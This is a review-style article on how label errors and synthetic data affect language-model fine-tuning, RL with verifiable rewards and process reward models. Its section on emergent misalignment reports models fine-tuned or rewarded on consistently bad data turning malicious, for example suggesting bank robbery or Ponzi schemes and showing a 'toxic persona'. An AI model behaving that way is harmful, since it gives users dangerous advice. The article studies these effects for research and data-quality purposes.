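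Some of the collapse on CoQA may be due to the form of the answers. When the share of synthetic data rose from 90% to 100%, exact matches with the reference fell from 36% to 14%. Ashok and May also used two looser scores, which count an answer as correct if one of the two texts contains the other. One of these halved, but the other stayed at 58%. Both should have fallen if the model had only become worse at finding answers. On ROPES both did fall, by 8 and 11 points, so form cannot explain all of the losses.

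A test on unfamiliar datasets supports this. Ashok and May trained models on two fact-verification datasets and tested them on a third. Replacing all the human data with synthetic data lowered accuracy from 70% to 64% on WANLI, from 83% to 76% on FEVER and from 72% to 64% on SciFact. The decline was fairly steady. They tried no mixture between 75% and 100% synthetic, so they could have missed a sharp drop in the last tenth, but accuracy fell by at most three points over that whole range. A handful of human examples seems to help so much mainly when they resemble the test, because they show the model what kind of question to expect and what kind of answer to give. The steady loss looks more like a real difference in quality between human and synthetic data.

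*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) also reports a gradual decline in performance as machine-written data replaced real data, even where the machine-written text made the dataset more diverse. Its experiments fine-tuned models of 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two, keeping the total dataset size fixed. The paper attributes the decline to the growing difference between the training text and real text.

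### Wrong labels on the same texts

An experimenter can isolate the effect of label errors by keeping the human-written texts and changing only who labels them. Lu and Smith (2025) did this with four classification tasks in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. They trained RoBERTa, a small classifier, on either gold labels or labels from two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. For the last column, the 7B model labelled each text several times with different examples in its prompt, and a human label replaced its answers whenever they disagreed.

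| Task | Gold labels | 3B labels | 7B labels | 7B labels, disagreements relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95.1% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 81.6% |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 89.2% |

Machine labels were nearly as good as gold for film reviews, an easy and very familiar task, and much worse for political manifestos. The errors were concentrated in the rarer classes, and the trained classifiers reproduced them. Accuracy also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

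error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the correct distribution of labels for a text, P_S is the machine's distribution and P̂ is what the classifier learns. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. More data shrinks the second term, because the classifier gets better at imitating the machine, but it doesn't change the first term.

The classifiers also became less stable. With gold labels, 82% of the predictions on manifestos stayed the same across all five training runs. With 7B labels, only 30% did, even fewer than the 50% with 3B labels. A developer who trains just once would not notice this and could deploy a model whose decisions on individual texts depend heavily on chance.

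Having people relabel the texts on which the 7B model was least confident did not help. Accuracy on each of the last three tasks was lower than with no relabelling, by about two points or less. Relabelling the disagreements recovered most of the loss. This suggests that the 7B model was often confident when it was wrong, and that changing the prompt exposed mistakes that low confidence did not.

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorted labels before training by whether GPT-4's answers agreed. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a US governor's speech contains a checkable fact. GPT-4 answered in three ways: immediately, after separating the facts in the sentence from the opinions, and after arguing both sides. All three answers agreed for 49% of the sentences in the test set, and GPT-4 was right on 98.5% of those, compared with the experts' average of 94.9%. On the rest, GPT-4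 was right 74.6% of the time and the experts 90.8%.

The variety of methods was important. When GPT-4 instead answered the same simple prompt eleven times, all eleven answers agreed for 58% of the sentences, but only 84% of those unanimous labels were right.

Ni and colleagues then built three training sets. The silver set had 4,336 sentences with unanimous labels, and the bronze set had 5,320 sentences with split votes. The gold set had 1,953 sentences. People labelled the split cases in it, but nobody checked GPT-4's unanimous labels, so only 53% of the gold labels came from people. With training sets of equal size, RoBERTa did almost as well when trained on silver as on gold, but much worse when trained on bronze. Adding silver data to gold data helped most when there were only 500 gold sentences.

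Even if bronze errors were random, an error rate e of 25% would make each bronze label worth only about a quarter of a clean one, by the formula (1 − 2e)². Bronze sentences are also harder, and half of them are labelled positive, compared with 68% in silver and 64% in the test set. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of label errors with the effect of different inputs. Gold's small lead over silver could likewise come from its hard sentences, which silver excludes by design.

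The doctoral thesis *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing* (Zhu, 2025) compares random label errors with realistic ones. On a news classification task, assigning 40% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of BERT, another small classifier, only from 94.4% to 92.4%. BERT learned the general pattern first and memorised the wrong labels later, so this result depended on stopping the training early. Without early stopping, accuracy fell to 84.5%. Labels from simple keyword rules did far more damage. On Hausa news headlines, accuracy was 84% with human labels and 47% with the rules' labels. For Yorùbá, the rules made relatively few errors, yet accuracy still fell from 74% to 65%. The Hausa and Yorùbá datasets are much smaller, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if random errors average out and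 systematic ones don't.

### The case for a few good examples

Many developers believe that a small set of excellent examples is enough for fine-tuning. The idea owes much to LIMA, a 2023 paper in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They argued that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the format for its answers. In AlpaGasus, from the same year, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade 52,000 machine-written examples and kept about 9,000. Fine-tuning on those produced a better model than fine-tuning on the full set. This suggests that quality matters more than quantity, but because machines both wrote and selected the examples, it doesn't show that human labels are better than machine labels.

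Zhu tested the idea on translation with Llama 2 7B. After fine-tuning on just 32 professionally translated sentence pairs, the model translated as well as or better than three general-purpose chat models of the same size. Increasing the set from 32 to 1,024 pairs added about 2 points on COMET, a quality score from 0 to 100, and increasing it to nearly 75,000 added only another half point. A few examples can bring out an ability the model already has, but they do little to create a new one. Fine-tuning on 1,024 pairs in Icelandic or Hausa, which Llama 2 had hardly seen in pretraining, brought only modest gains.

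The examples in a small training set also need to be good. Zhu found that 32 high-quality pairs gave better results than 1,024 of medium quality. To make the poorer data, Zhu replaced one side of each pair with a machine translation, either of the whole sentence or word by word. Replacing only one side separates errors in the input from errors in the output, which Ashok and May's design could not do.

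Errors in the output, the text the model is trained to produce, did much more harm than errors in the input, which sometimes even improved translation out of English. After training with word-by-word German as the output, the model also translated literally in other directions, turning a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" into "The find I honestly said very annoying." This suggests that a developer with little money for checking data should check answers before prompts, at least for tasks like translation.

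Poor outputs can still be useful if the model learns that they are poor. In another experiment, Zhu and co-workers took 4,400 source sentences and collected the official reference translation of each, along with four translations from the model they wanted to improve. Two professional translators scored every translation from 1 to 6. In 21% of cases the model's main translation scored higher than the reference, so imitating the references would sometimes have made the model worse.

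The training method raised the probability of better translations relative to worse ones, in proportion to the gap in their scores. For two translations whose scores differ by d, it maximises

sigmoid(d × [log π(better) − log π(worse)]),

where π is the probability the model gives to a translation. If the model considers both equally likely, a gap of 3 points pushes them apart fifteen times as strongly as a gap of 0.2. Like NVIDIA's RPO, this avoids punishing a good answer that narrowly lost.

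The method raised the average COMET score from 81.3 to 83.0. Fine-tuning on either the reference translations of the same sentences or the highest-scored translations reached only 82.1, and adding up to 1.4 million ordinary sentence pairs never raised the score to 83.0. When the method used only the ranking and ignored how far apart the scores were, it reached 82.2, so most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from the detailed human scores. The poorer translations cost almost nothing to produce and were valuable because professionals had judged each one.

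### Stronger labellers and generators

GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models are weak by current standards, and newer models often label as well as people. *HUME* (2025) compares GPT-5 with human annotators on several classification tasks. GPT-5 scored higher on English sentiment (100% against 77.5%) and Norwegian sentiment (92.5% against 85%). People did slightly better on Arabic sentiment (95% against 92.5%) and on recognising emotions (46% against 38%). Each score seems to be based on only a few dozen items. Both GPT-5 and people scored low on emotions, which suggests that the task is ambiguous or that its reference labels are unreliable.

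Classifiers trained on machine labels can now match those trained on human labels in some difficult tasks. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) describes a media bias classifier trained on 48,000 machine-labelled examples. On two benchmarks it came close to or beat a classifier trained on human labels, and it outperformed every language model that had labelled its training data, but stress tests exposed some weaknesses.

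Human labels may be unreliable. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) concerns habitual errors of thinking, such as assuming the worst, which experts often classify differently. In one configuration, a model trained on machine labels improved on its baseline by 33%, and one trained on the original human labels improved by 16%. However, each model had its own baseline. The result may show that the machine labels were more consistent and easier to learn, but it does not show that they were more accurate.

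Stronger generators have not closed the gap between wholly synthetic and human examples. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 70B write training examples for four classification tasks in 11 languages. Smaller models trained on as few as 50 of these examples beat Llama 3 70B itself on average. Synthetic examples were about as useful as human ones when there were very few of either, but their benefit soon levelled off while human examples kept helping. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic text being less varied and less informative. Fine-tuning also failed outright more often on synthetic examples than on human ones, because the models quickly overfitted to them.

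Banerjee and colleagues compared the two kinds of data at equal cost. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers from preference pairs, then applied DPO to the pairs. An LLM judge compared the results with reference answers. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 human-labelled pairs, HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but human data never caught up on summarisation.

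Fine-tuning on a small human-labelled set could make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of its summarisation comparisons before fine-tuning, but only 20% after fine-tuning on 230 human-labelled pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

These results reflect more than who labelled the data. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones, so the models trained on human data were imitating older and probably worse text. The price of $1.30 comes from crowdwork and is likely too low for HelpSteer3, which used several annotators per pair, and a realistic price would make human data look even worse.

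Banerjee and colleagues also found that mixing the two sources did not beat the better source alone, which seems to contradict Ashok and May. But they tested only mixtures that spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data, so each contained at least 9,500 human-labelled pairs. They did not test anything like Ashok and May's mixture of 125 human and 4,875 synthetic examples, which would cost about $210 at Banerjee and colleagues' prices, with 77% of the money spent on the human examples.

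## Wrong answers in training data, when imitated and when rewarded

A maths problem with a wrong answer can harm training in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a worked solution that ends in the wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards those that match the wrong answer. Using silver labels for fine-tuning and gold labels for rewards assumes that wrong answers do more harm in reinforcement learning. This seems right for mathematics, although researchers disagree about how sensitive reinforcement learning is to them. Fine-tuning also tolerates wrong answers only up to a point, which depends on what the bad examples have in common.

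### Imitating solutions that end in the wrong answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate such chains, and many first discard the ones that reach a wrong answer. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested whether this filtering helps. They generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, applied a filter, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 31,600 of those that remained. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it separately on 31,600 answers picked at random and on all 63,200.

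In mathematics, the model trained on randomly selected answers averaged 64.8% on three benchmarks, and the one trained on all the answers averaged 65.6%. When a GPT model checked the answers first, the average was 61.4%. The standard errors are about one point, so the check probably did some harm. In code and science, the best filters selected for resemblance to DeepSeek-R1's writing and for length. They did no better than keeping all the answers, so the team left the answers in its final set of 1.2 million examples unfiltered.

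A correctness filter may do harm by making the training set easier, since wrong answers cluster on hard problems. Elsewhere in the same project, selecting questions that a model rated difficult or answered at length raised scores by 4 to 6 points. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from Alibaba. Its students averaged 71.6% in mathematics, compared with 64.8% for students of DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B on several benchmarks. The checker in the filtering experiment was a language model, so the result doesn't show what a filter with reliable answers would achieve.

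Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, went further and trained one model only on solutions with wrong final answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions by an early version of QwQ, and separately on about the same number of wrong ones. They also damaged the correct solutions in various ways. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

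| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions, 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct solutions, 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| Correct solutions, 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
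| Correct solutions, extra steps inserted at the 67% level | 52.0% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers gave about three-quarters of the improvement that training on correct ones did. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where the model solved nine of the 30 problems instead of twelve. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the difference was 0.6 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the problems that QwQ got wrong were probably harder than the ones it got right.

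A wrong final answer may matter so little because it makes up only a few of the thousands of tokens in a long solution. The rest still shows the model how to break up a problem, check a result and go back after a dead end. Shuffling or deleting steps does more harm because it destroys that pattern, even when every number is right. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than content, but content still matters, since the model was useless once all the digits were random.

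### How a reference answer steers reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts each problem several times. A program called the verifier compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the most popular algorithm for this, then works out how much better each attempt did than the others in its group:

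advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The reference answer therefore determines whether the whole solution, including its reasoning, becomes more or less probable.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 12. Five of them reach 12, two reach 15 and one reaches 20. With the right reference answer, the five correct attempts get an advantage of +0.77 and the others get −1.29. If the reference answer is mistakenly 15, the two attempts that reach 15 get +1.73 and the five correct ones get −0.58. Training then suppresses good reasoning and strongly reinforces bad reasoning. If the reference answer is 999, which no attempt reaches, all eight rewards are zero, so the advantages are also zero and the model learns nothing from the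 problem.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it cannot. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with different shares of each. The model averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks before training.

| Share of wrong reference answers | Inactive (the model never gives them) | Active (the model sometimes gives them) |
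|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active errors did more harm than inactive ones at every level, though the difference was under a point at 50%. At 90%, active errors left the model worse than before training, while inactive errors still allowed a gain of 11 points. Silver reference answers are more likely to contain active errors, because a model similar to the one in training often makes the same plausible mistakes. A human typing error is more likely to be inactive.

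### Can wrong rewards work?

An experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that the reference answers hardly matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Its score on MATH-500 started at 49.4%. Correct reference answers raised it by 29.1 points, wrong ones by 24.1, and random rewards, which ignored the answer, by 21.4.

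To get the wrong reference answers, Shao and colleagues had the model solve each problem many times, took its most common answer, and kept the problems where that answer disagreed with the answer key. Every wrong reference was therefore an answer the model already gave, so training could reward it, which makes the large gain more surprising.

Much of the explanation is this particular model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run it. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time, far more often than those without. After training with wrong or random rewards, over 80% of its solutions used code, and over 90% did in some runs. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

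Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, lack this useful behaviour, and wrong or random rewards nearly always failed to improve them. Qwen also improved much less on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate its training data. The changes ranged from a small loss to a gain of 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards* is therefore weak evidence that a developer can do without correct labels. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability.

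Other researchers are even more sceptical. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to data contamination, in which the test problems had appeared in the model's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes them to memorised shortcuts that training activates.

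### Re-checking the wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong reference answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

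They then re-checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a program and a GPT-5 judge compared the "wrong" answers with those lists. After two rounds of improving the judge's instructions, the researchers found no mistakes in a random sample of 100 of its decisions, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The process removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. Some of the removed answers may have been wrong, because GPT-5 Pro also makes mistakes, but that only makes the set smaller.

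The 8 out of 20 is hard to reconcile with 16.4%. If 16.4% of the answers were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about once in a hundred tries. The first sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the re-check may have missed some correct answers. If it did miss some, the experiments below underestimate the harm from wrong answers.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers gave scores lower than training on clean data by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. *Spurious Rewards* had reported a gap of 5 points between wrong and clean answers on MATH-500. The two papers used somewhat different training settings, so the removed answers may not explain all of the increase in the gap.

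Smaller shares of wrong answers also did damage. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level. Since training on only wrong answers still improves this model's formatting and habits, the loss compared with clean data is a better measure of harm than the gain over the original model.

Training on wrong answers also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. When it was given several attempts at each problem, its score was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Its responses on AIME were also shorter, at 932 tokens compared with 1,343 after training on clean data. The model earned rewards far more easily during training than it did with clean data, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

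Completely random reference answers did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that inactive errors mostly waste effort. One possible reason is that a random number occasionally matches a wrong answer from the model. When one attempt in a group of 16 earns the only reward, its advantage is 3.9, so the model learns a lot from a chance match. Another possible reason is that Yang and colleagues kept at least 10% of their reference answers correct.

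### Repairing the training method instead of the data

Zhu and Kang tested five modifications of GRPO with half of the reference answers wrong. One, PGFC, adjusts the rewards to allow for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. The other four change how the algorithm samples, weights or limits its updates. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

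The failure of PGFC is what one would expect from the difference between random and systematic errors. PGFC assumes that every reward has the same chance of being wrong, as in Angluin and Laird's analysis. But a wrong reference answer makes the same mistake every time the problem comes up. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the condition for learning with a single quantity:

J = (share of correct solutions that get a reward) − (share of incorrect solutions that get a reward)

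As long as J is positive, errors mainly slow learning down. If the verifier reverses each reward with probability e, J is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, the same quantity that determined the effect of random flips. With 20% of rewards reversed, J is still 0.6. But on a problem with a wrong reference answer, correct solutions never get a reward and some incorrect ones do, so J is negative for that problem, whatever its average over the dataset. Progress then depends on what the model learns from the other problems.

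Early in Yang and colleagues' training runs, accuracy rose about equally on problems with right and wrong reference answers, because skills learned on the former carried over to the latter. Their method, Online Label Refinement, tries to exploit this by tracking the model's most common answer to each problem. If that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent over time, it replaces the reference answer. With half the reference answers wrong, the method raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones.

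Zhu and Kang did not test this method, so their negative result doesn't cover every correction. Their data would be a harder test, though, because each wrong reference answer began as the model's own most common answer. The method would at first confirm the mistakes it is supposed to remove.

In other experiments, modest error rates were tolerable. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs while corrupting some of the rewards. Performance stayed within 1 point of clean training at up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Part of this tolerance may come from drawing the errors afresh during training, so that a problem doesn't get the same wrong reward each time it appears.

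That explanation does not cover the results of *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which used the model's own most common mistakes as fixed wrong reference answers. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most combinations of model and subject still performed nearly as well as with clean training data. Llama was an exception in mathematics, where it easily fitted the wrong answers.

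The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of answers were wrong, which is of the same order as the losses Plesner and colleagues consider acceptable. If only a few per cent of a developer's answers are wrong and the errors are scattered, buying more problems may be more useful than checking every answer. When half of the answers are wrong, the evidence favours correcting the data.

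### Human answers that needed correcting

Human-written answers can also be wrong. BIRD is a widely used dataset for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. People wrote its reference queries, but the questions and databases are often ambiguous. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 random examples from its training set. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them independently, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the examples (62%).

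They then trained five open models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. The reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same result as the reference query. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. PGFC did not reliably help here either, and on one model it made the results worse.

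The test set also needed correcting. Zhu and Kang used a version in which a company called Arcwise had changed 161 of 498 examples, and two of the researchers had inspected the changes. On the uncorrected test set, a model could have lost points for a correct query, and models that had learned the annotators' mistakes might have scored better than they should have.

A loss of this size from human errors is striking, because training on wholly wrong answers lowered mathematics scores by about 9 points. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and the corrected training file seems to have had 588 examples rather than 600. Still, carefully checking a few hundred examples made a large difference to models with up to 685 billion parameters. A developer who already has a human-labelled set may gain more from rechecking it than from buying more labels of the same quality.

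### When the bad examples have something in common

Fine-tuning tolerates wrong solutions, but not every kind of bad example. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it with other kinds of data. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these areas led to malicious or unethical answers elsewhere, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the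 model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. The subtly wrong answers, which a quick read through the data could miss, had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

The OpenAI team then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With insecure code, it appeared at 75% and was mild. These are the lowest shares at which the test detected a problem, and the team does not regard them as safe limits. The test used 44 questions and a strict definition of misalignment, so it could miss rare or unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour.

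Changes inside the model appeared with much less bad data. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity rose substantially after fine-tuning on data that was as little as 5% bad, when the test still showed no misalignment.

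Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong examples from 10% to 90% in code, finance, health and law, again with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. Moral alignment suffered noticeably in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and it hardly changed in code. This threshold is much higher than the one OpenAI found for health advice, perhaps because the tests differed.

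The paper is unreliable on smaller shares of wrong data. Its results section calls the effects of 10% to 25% insignificant, but its conclusion calls them dramatic. It also compares the fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o instead of a model fine-tuned only on correct examples, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the wrong data and how much from fine-tuning itself.

### Why consistent wrongness teaches more

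OpenAI's explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including careless and malicious ones. When the fine-tuning examples all give bad advice, training can easily fit them by making such a character more active, which raises the probability of every example at once. But the character also has opinions about money, power and the user's safety, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

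A simplified calculation shows why a small share of bad examples can start the process. Let q be the probability that the model gives harmful advice and s the share of training examples that contain it. If the model can't tell in advance which examples will be harmful, fine-tuning maximises on average

s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q).

This expression increases with q as long as q is smaller than s. A model that almost never gives harmful advice will therefore become more likely to give it even if only 5% of its training examples contain it, which fits the early activity of the toxic persona feature. The good examples limit how much more likely it becomes.

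Scattered mistakes don't share a single cause of this kind. A misread number in one solution and a dropped minus sign in another have little in common, so no one change to the model makes both much more probable. The model can memorise each mistake separately or treat it as noise. In this respect fine-tuning resembles the earlier examples of random and systematic errors, except that in fine-tuning the systematic error can spread to subjects absent from the training data.

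How the wrong answers were produced may matter more than their subject. Li and colleagues and the OpenAI team both trained on wrong answers to maths questions. Li and colleagues used a model's failed attempts to solve the problems, whereas the OpenAI team used answers from GPT-4o, which was instructed to answer incorrectly. The errors in ordinary silver data are mostly unintended, so the data is probably less dangerous than the OpenAI experiments suggest at the same error rate. However, Li and colleagues measured only accuracy, so they would not have detected a change in the trained model's character.

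A training set with a low average error rate can still include a batch of consistently harmful examples, and diluting that batch with unrelated material may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding ordinary chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but did not remove it. Some bad examples may also contribute more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates each training example's influence to investigate which ones cause the misalignment, which could help developers decide which examples to check.

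Rewarding consistently bad answers can have the same effect as imitating them. The OpenAI team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher rewards for inaccurate answers in health, law, car maintenance and code. The model became misaligned in many of these areas, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. A "bad boy" persona appeared in some of the models' chains of thought. Since a reward is only a number, the model could not have copied this persona from the training text and must have drawn it from what it had already learned.

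The effect is also fairly easy to reverse once noticed. The OpenAI team fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code with correct code, and 120 examples were enough to lower its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The team therefore recommends that developers prioritize verifying the data they use near the end of training.

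## Step-by-step labels for mathematics: people, model judges and simulated completions

A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step and still be rewarded as a success if the reward depends only on the final answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts check 1,700 machine-written solutions with right answers. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems (from the GSM8K collection), 18.8% of those to competition problems (from MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, respectively).

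A process reward model is meant to catch such steps. It scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the whole solution one score. To rank whole solutions, developers typically multiply the step scores or take the lowest. Training a process reward model requires a label for every step. Gold labels are therefore very expensive, so researchers have tried several kinds of silver ones.

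### Three sources of step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. This kept the effort close to that of judging a whole solution and made step labels easier to compare with whole-solution labels. Labellers could see the final answer but not a reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

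An LLM judge can do the same job from a prompt. It reads the problem and the solution, checks each paragraph in turn and stops at the first error.

Monte Carlo estimation avoids judging the step at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, have a language model complete the solution several times from a given step, and then compare the final answers with the answer key. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

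- hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, otherwise 0
- soft label = the share of completions that reach the right answer

Labelling steps with simulated completions needs no people beyond those who wrote the answer key, but it takes a lot of computing. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution requires 80.

### How a wrong step gets a good label

Take the problem of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 55. Suppose a model writes this solution:

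1. Pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, which gives 5 pairs.
2. Each pair adds up to 10.
3. The total is 5 × 10 = 50.

Step 2 is wrong, because each pair adds up to 11. To label the step, a model continues the solution eight times from the end of it. In seven completions, the model multiplies 5 by 10 and gets 50. In the other, it checks a pair, notices that 1 + 10 is 11, and gets 55. Because one of the eight completions reaches the right answer, the hard label for step 2 is "correct" and the soft label is 0.125. If all eight completions from step 3 end in 50, step 3 gets the label "wrong", so the training data puts the first error one step too late.

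If the model recovers from a wrong step with probability p, then N completions give that step a hard label of "correct" with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 10%, this probability rises from 34% with four completions to 57% with eight. With eight, the label is wrong more often than right, and in Angluin and Laird's analysis more data cannot remove that kind of error. Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the model can finish correctly from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail 66% of the time, so the correct step is labelled "wrong".

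On 160 hand-checked steps from GSM8K, Wang, Li and colleagues found that hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions, but less often with more. On the harder problems of PRM800K, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that Monte Carlo labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. They tried models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better, perhaps because a stronger model also recovers from more mistakes.

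The reward model learns these errors. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels gave that step 89 out of 100.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared where Monte Carlo labels and human experts placed the first error in a solution. The labels that placed it too early were mostly on problems the completing model rarely solved. On problems the model usually solved, fewer labels were wrong, and those tended to place the error too late.

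### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on each set and tested the resulting reward models in two ways.

One test was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Its 3,400 solutions have labels from experts with doctoral-level mathematics. Up to five experts labelled each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 30% on which three of them did not agree. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

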